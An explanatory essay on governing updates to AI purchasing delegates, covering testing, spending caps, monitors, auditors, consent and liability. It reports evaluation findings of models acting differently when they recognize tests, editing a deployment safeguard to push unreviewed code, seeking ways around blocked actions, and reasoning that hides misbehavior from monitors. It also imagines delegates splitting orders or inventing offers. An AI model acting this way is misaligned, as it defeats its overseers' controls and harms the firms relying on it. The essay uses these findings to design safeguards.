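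A model may recognize a test without changing its behavior. If its behavior does change, it may be more careful because it expects to be graded, or less careful because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The second possibility also matters in real transactions, since a delegate that mistook a real seller for a test seller could sign a contract that it thought was harmless. OpenAI's system card notes that, in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting out of scope.

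Building tests from real work can make them less obvious to the model. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its employees, kept each conversation up to a certain point, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each continue from there. Another AI model simulated the responses from software tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's continuations and 34 of GPT-6 Astra's. When OpenAI removed the cases in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, though the models may have recognized some tests without saying so.

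The firm's provider could do the same with last year's orders by stopping each negotiation just before the delegate's decision and letting both versions continue from there. The test would then include the firm's actual sellers, products and odd phrasing. It would work less well for long negotiations, because once the new version makes a different offer, nobody knows how the real seller would have replied. OpenAI's reconstructions were also imperfect, since GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with less than 1% of the original conversations, which came from several models.

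Better results in future tests may also be ambiguous. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was easy to see, because it suggested OpenAI would notice worse behavior too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A principal who sees breaches drop suddenly after an update would need to consider that explanation, though a real improvement would produce the same figures.

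### Limits that don't depend on the model

The best answer to these difficulties is for the firm to put its hard limits in systems that the delegate doesn't control, so that it doesn't rely on tests for every protection. If the firm's payment card rejects any charge above $5,000, the delegate can't make an $8,000 payment on that card, however it interprets its mandate. The firm still needs to test the card's rule, but that rule is simple and doesn't change when the supplier replaces the model.

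The approval policy in OpenAI's tests was a weaker protection because it consisted of instructions to the model. GPT-6 Astra still made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of cases with the policy in place. The firm would do better to have the order system hold any nonreturnable item until the office manager approves it.

A delegate must not be able to change the limits set on it from outside. In OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, an employee asked GPT-6 Astra to deploy emergency changes from a side copy of the code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main copy. The model edited the safeguard to allow an exception, then tried to deploy the changes. Such cases were rare, but they show why a delegate shouldn't have a password that lets it change its own spending cap.

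The firm also needs to know what the delegate does after a limit stops it. OpenAI tested this by having workplace software block an action. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the block in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%, mostly in low-stakes situations. A purchasing delegate whose $6,000 order is blocked might split it into two $3,000 orders. The firm should therefore include blocked orders in its tests and cap total spending as well as the size of each order.

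Gradual release limits the damage from a bad version, but by itself it provides little evidence that a version will stay within its mandate. Suppose the firm places ten orders during the 14 days when a new version may handle only orders under $500. Total spending would stay below $5,000, but ten orders without a breach would still leave an upper bound of about 26% on the breach rate.

The provider can learn more by combining results from many customers. If 400 firms each complete ten orders without a breach, the upper bound on the breach rate falls below 0.1%, provided that their orders and limits are similar and that someone would notice a breach. The provider should start with a small group of customers, since releasing the new version to all 400 at once would expose them all to the same fault.

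Monitoring can continue after that, and software can check the price, seller and return terms of every order, so the firm doesn't have to rely on a sample for those. Judging whether the delegate negotiated honestly is harder, and an update can make the monitor less effective. OpenAI uses monitors that read both a model's actions and its written reasoning, but found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal misbehavior. The provider should retest the monitor with each new version by planting known violations and counting how many it catches.

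### Harms within the limits

External limits work best when a few facts about the order are enough for software to detect the harm. They do much less to prevent bad deals or false statements by the delegate.

| What the new version might do | What could stop or reveal it |
|---|---|
| Pay $9,000 for one order | A cap on each payment |
| Buy from an unapproved seller | A list of permitted sellers in the order system |
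| Split a $9,000 purchase into two orders | A check for several orders to the same seller within a few days |
| Pay $1,400 for chairs that cost $1,150 elsewhere | Price comparisons |
| Hint to a seller that the firm would pay more | A person or monitor reading the conversation |
| Invent a lower offer from a rival | A check of the delegate's statements against its records |

Poor bargains can cost more than an occasional breach. If the firm places 40 orders a month at an average of $1,200, a version that overpays by 3% costs it about $17,000 a year. A payment cap would not stop any of those orders. The firm's price test, which allows an increase of up to 2%, protects the firm better, and tests are good at measuring such averages.

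False statements are harder to deal with. They may be too rare for 500 tests to reveal, and an order that follows one can still be within every limit. The firm could remove most of the opportunity for them by letting the delegate send only a form with the item, quantity, price and delivery date. The delegate then couldn't invent a rival's offer, but it also couldn't say that the firm would accept a later delivery in return for a discount unless the form had a field for that. The firm would therefore give up some of the negotiating skill it wanted from the new model.

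## Who would review the plan, consent to it and answer for a bad update

The firm's limits and tests protect it only if they are well designed and the provider follows them. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan, but a delegate's provider might write the plan, run the tests and judge the results itself.

| | Medical device with a PCCP | AI delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the plan | The maker | Probably the provider |
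| Who reviews it | FDA staff | The principal, if anyone |
| Who tests each new version | The maker | The provider |
| Who can inspect the evidence | FDA inspectors | Whoever the contract names |
| Who acts on departures | The FDA | The principal, under the contract |
| What outsiders can see | A public summary | Nothing, unless the provider publishes it |

A device maker can also ask the FDA to comment on a draft plan before filing it. The agency's reviewers will say whether the changes are suitable for a plan and what evidence would support them. The office manager has no such experts to ask about a provider's draft.

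Outsiders also get less protection under a delegate's plan. A patient doesn't choose the hospital's software, but the FDA considers patients' safety when it reviews a plan, and in 2020 it asked a committee of patients for advice on AI devices. A stationery seller has a stake in the delegate's updates too, since a new version might lie to it about a rival's offer. But the seller doesn't see the plan or the tests, and the firm has little reason to make them strict for the seller's benefit.

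### Why a provider would want a loose plan

A provider gains from a broad list of permitted changes, because it can make every listed change without asking hundreds of customers for consent. It also gains from lenient tests, which let it release more versions and switch to a cheaper model sooner.

The provider usually has less to lose from a bad update than the customer. Suppose the firm pays $100 a month for its delegate. If the updated delegate commits the firm to $57,600 of supplies over a year, the provider might lose a customer worth $1,200 a year. The conflict of interest is worse if sellers pay the provider a percentage of each sale, because the provider would then earn more from a version that accepts higher prices.

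A provider that wants to keep its customers has some reason to be careful. If its delegate ordered ten times as many chairs as a customer needed, customers would notice and leave. They are less likely to notice a delegate that overpays by 3%, so competition gives the provider little reason to test for such mistakes.

### Three possible reviewers

The principal, here the office manager, is the obvious person to review the plan. She knows which mistakes would hurt the firm, doesn't work for the provider, and can stop an update by withdrawing the delegate's authority. But she may not be able to judge the statistics. She might notice that no test covers chairs that can't be returned, but miss that the provider's price test doesn't account for chance.

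An independent auditor could check the statistics, but an audit may cost too much for one firm. If it cost $60,000, it would equal more than 10% of the $576,000 the firm spends on supplies each year. If 400 customers shared the same plan and audit, each would pay $150. Sharing works only if their mandates and delegates are similar enough for the same tests to apply.

An auditor that the provider chooses and pays may worry about losing the work by rejecting too many updates. Customers could avoid this by having a trade association choose the auditor, whose fee wouldn't depend on the result. The auditor has no power to stop an update unless the contract provides it. The contract could, for example, require the firm's order system to reject any new version that lacks the auditor's signed approval.

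Even specialists find this work difficult. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, says that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from testing a model to a whole system or several interacting agents. A purchasing delegate is hard to test because its results depend on its model, instructions and tools, and on how sellers respond.

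A public authority could have expert staff, independence from the provider and legal power to stop an update. It would also be slow and expensive. The FDA typically takes five months over a 510(k) submission for an AI device. If an authority took that long over a change outside the firm's plan, a supplier that gave 60 days' notice would have withdrawn the old model before the decision. Individual approval seems excessive for delegates that buy office supplies, though it might be worthwhile for those that manage pensions.

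An authority could spend less by, for example, publishing a standard plan with minimum protections and punishing providers that lie about their test results. The architecture firm would probably do best if a shared auditor checked the tests while the firm set the limits and kept the power to refuse an update. Consumers need the public authority more, because they can rarely organize an audit or change a provider's terms.

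### Audit laws and embedded evaluators

Outside review of AI companies expanded in 2026, but none of the new arrangements would approve an update to the firm's delegate.

California's governor signed two bills on AI audits in September. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, the journalist Ramos reports. AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors. Starting January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The firm's plan is a private contract, so checking it wouldn't normally count as such an audit. The auditor also gives its report to the company it audited, so customers might never see it. Registration doesn't mean that California endorses the auditor.

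The firm could still copy some of the registry's rules. Auditors may not assess their own work or have interests that would impair their independence, and they must report what they didn't assess. The final law also bars individual auditors from taking a job with the audited company, but only while they are taking part in the audit. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from doing so for 12 months afterward.

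These rules add to the cost of an audit. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that running an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the state recover its reasonable costs through fees. If 200 auditors shared a cost of $5 million, each would pay $25,000 a year.

Illinois goes further in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it could apply to the supplier of the delegate's model but probably not to a small company that rents it.

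The Illinois audit mainly concerns how a developer manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could therefore pass its audit and then release a model that regularly overspends on printer paper. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but the report covers matters such as intended uses and catastrophic risks, so it is unlikely to mention self-renewing orders.

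Before the law passed, critics doubted that auditors had clear standards to apply. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade group, said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to the newspaper publisher CNHI. Didech, a lawmaker who defended the requirement, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits, the radio station Rewind 93.5 reports. Amendments clarified who could be an auditor, but having capable firms doesn't resolve Linero's objection about standards.

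Developers have also voluntarily admitted outside evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and access to many internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish.

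OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

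Both developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing significant business ties of this kind.

This work could still help the firm. If Apollo found that a model concealed its actions, every provider using that model would need to know. But Apollo won't test whether the firm's delegate, with its own instructions and tools, still asks the office manager before buying chairs that can't be returned.

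### What people can't know about an update

The principal needs to know what an update changed, no matter who reviews it. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for when a system gives a different output for the same input after an update and users can't tell why.

This can happen because nobody recorded the relevant information, because users can't get it in time, or because they can't make sense of it. The restaurant owner's provider may never have tested self-renewing orders, may have tested them but left the result in an engineer's files, or may have sent her the result on page 31 of a 40-page report.

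An update can cause this problem even if it improves average performance. In an example from Ferrario and Hatherley, software recommends whether to treat a stroke patient locally, transfer the patient or keep monitoring. After eight months, the hospitals' scanners get new firmware, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall performance improves slightly, but the software now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors who had learned when to trust the old version may not know that some of what they learned no longer applies.

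Ferrario and Hatherley would have the provider notify users when

Δ(m₀, mₜ) > ε

Here m₀ is a set of measurements taken when the system first went into use, mₜ is the set of the same measurements taken after an update, Δ is the distance between the two sets, and ε is a threshold fixed in advance. One simple way to calculate Δ is to add up the size of each change.

Suppose the original delegate asks for approval in 12% of test negotiations, gives up the right to return goods in 4%, and walks away in 6%. For a new version, the figures are 11%, 7% and 5%. The distance between the two versions is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 percentage points, so customers would get a notice if the threshold were 4 points.

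Because the rule compares each update with the original version, several small changes in the same direction will eventually trigger a notice. But if a later version returned to the original figures, the distance would be zero and customers would get no notice, even if they had spent a year getting used to the other version. The provider should therefore also compare each update with the last version it told customers about. An auditor should approve the measurements and the threshold, since a provider could avoid sending notices by setting the threshold too high.

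When a notice is due, Ferrario and Hatherley suggest covering changes in performance and behavior, new limits or known weaknesses, and the reason for the update in plain language. People using the system should get a short message where they work, and auditors a full record. The restaurant owner's message might read:

> Your delegate uses a new model from June 3. In 20 tests with self-renewing orders, the new model signed 18 of the orders without asking you. The old model asked you every time. You can keep the old model until August 2.

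She could act on that, whereas an announcement of a "smarter, faster" delegate would be useless to her. But the notice can only include differences that someone has looked for, and Ferrario and Hatherley haven't tested whether such notices help people use a changed system well.

### Whether agreement to unseen changes is consent

A customer who accepts "any update that improves the service" can't know what she has agreed to. Courts and legislatures have faced a similar problem with standard terms that let one side change a contract or service.

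The phone company Talk America changed its contract by posting new terms on its website. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a US appeals court held that the new terms didn't bind a customer who had received no notice, because he couldn't agree to changes he didn't know about. The case concerned the wording of a contract, so it doesn't settle what happens when a delegate's behavior changes but the wording doesn't. But it suggests that continuing to use a delegate is poor evidence of consent to an update the user wasn't told about.

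Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services, a trader can change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. The trader must also inform the consumer clearly and charge nothing extra. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the consumer can generally end the contract free of charge within 30 days, unless the trader lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost.

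The directive therefore lets consumers agree in advance to changes they haven't seen, but only under certain conditions. It would probably cover a delegate sold to consumers as a digital service, though a consumer has to notice the harm before using the right to leave. The directive doesn't generally protect businesses, so the restaurant owner couldn't rely on it for a delegate that buys her produce, even if she has no more bargaining power than a household.

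A supermarket chain is in a much better position. It can insist on its own tests, an outside audit and continued access to the old version, because the provider wants to keep a large customer. But the provider may not be able to get the same terms from its model supplier. Khan and Saeed warn that a company building a medical product on someone else's model may have "no contractual lever" to obtain the documentation it needs, and they advise making that documentation a condition of purchase. A delegate's provider should also make notice of model changes a condition of purchase, since it will have less leverage once it has built its product on the model.

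One reply is that people often authorize decisions they can't foresee. A firm that hires a purchasing manager doesn't know every order the manager will place, but it sets a budget and can dismiss the manager. Similarly, a principal could reasonably accept unseen updates if the limits are narrow and she can withdraw. She would be agreeing to a certain amount of risk, which she can judge without understanding the software.

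This is persuasive when the limits cap the loss. Suppose a household's delegate can spend up to $150 a week on groceries and can't sign contracts. If someone checks the orders every two weeks, a bad update can waste at most about $300 before anyone notices. The household can decide whether to accept that loss without knowing how the next model works.

The reply is much weaker if the delegate can sign a two-year phone contract, because it could do so within an hour of an update. The right to withdraw is also of little use if the old version is unavailable, every rival uses the same new model, or leaving means losing years of saved preferences. A consumer plan should therefore start with low spending limits, no long contracts and the option to delay an update. Agreeing to a short list of changes on those terms seems like meaningful consent, unlike agreeing that the provider "may update the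 service at any time".

### Who pays after a bad update

When a delegate makes an unauthorized purchase, the firm may still have to pay the seller. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for a deal if its own conduct led the other side to believe that its agent had permission. How courts will apply this to AI delegates is uncertain, so the contract should settle when the firm can recover its loss from the provider. One possible division is:

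| What happened | Who would bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The provider skipped a required test or released a change outside the plan | The provider, in full |
| The update met the plan, but the delegate paid up to 2% more | The firm, which accepted that margin |
| The update met the plan, but the delegate broke a fixed limit | The provider, up to an agreed amount |
| The supplier changed the model without warning | The provider, which could claim from the supplier if their contract allows |

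Responsibility should be easiest to assign when an update breaks the plan, but a general limit on liability could still leave the firm with most of the loss. Suppose the provider releases a version with an unapproved signature tool, and the firm has to pay $6,000 to cancel a contract that the delegate signed. If the limit is three months' fees, or $300, the firm bears the other $5,700. The contract between the provider and the firm should not apply any such limit to departures from the plan.

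The firm also has to prove that a departure happened, and the provider has most of the evidence. The contract could require the provider to keep its test records, and could treat missing records as a departure.

Responsibility for losses is harder to assign when the update met the plan. In a continuation of Ferrario and Hatherley's stroke example, the updated software wrongly recommends monitoring a patient instead of transferring them, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the update stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew how the software had changed four days earlier.

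One proposal would have the provider send a notice of an update and the hospital acknowledge it. If the provider decided that an update didn't need a notice, it would be responsible for that decision. These records would help establish who knew what, but a provider might argue that a customer who clicked "OK" had accepted the loss. The contract should say that acknowledging a notice proves only that the customer received it.

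Fines are unlikely to compensate the firm. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation of the state's new law and up to $3 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the law gives private parties no right to sue.

It seems fair for the provider to pay for at least some breaches of fixed limits even when it followed the plan, because it can improve the tests and spread the cost among its customers. It would probably charge them more. An extra $5 a month from each of 400 customers would raise $24,000 a year, enough to pay four cancellation fees of $6,000. But if one update caused delegates to sign unwanted contracts for all 400 customers, the fees would total $2.4 million. Releasing the update to 20 customers first would limit the loss to $120,000, if someone noticed the contracts before the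 wider release.
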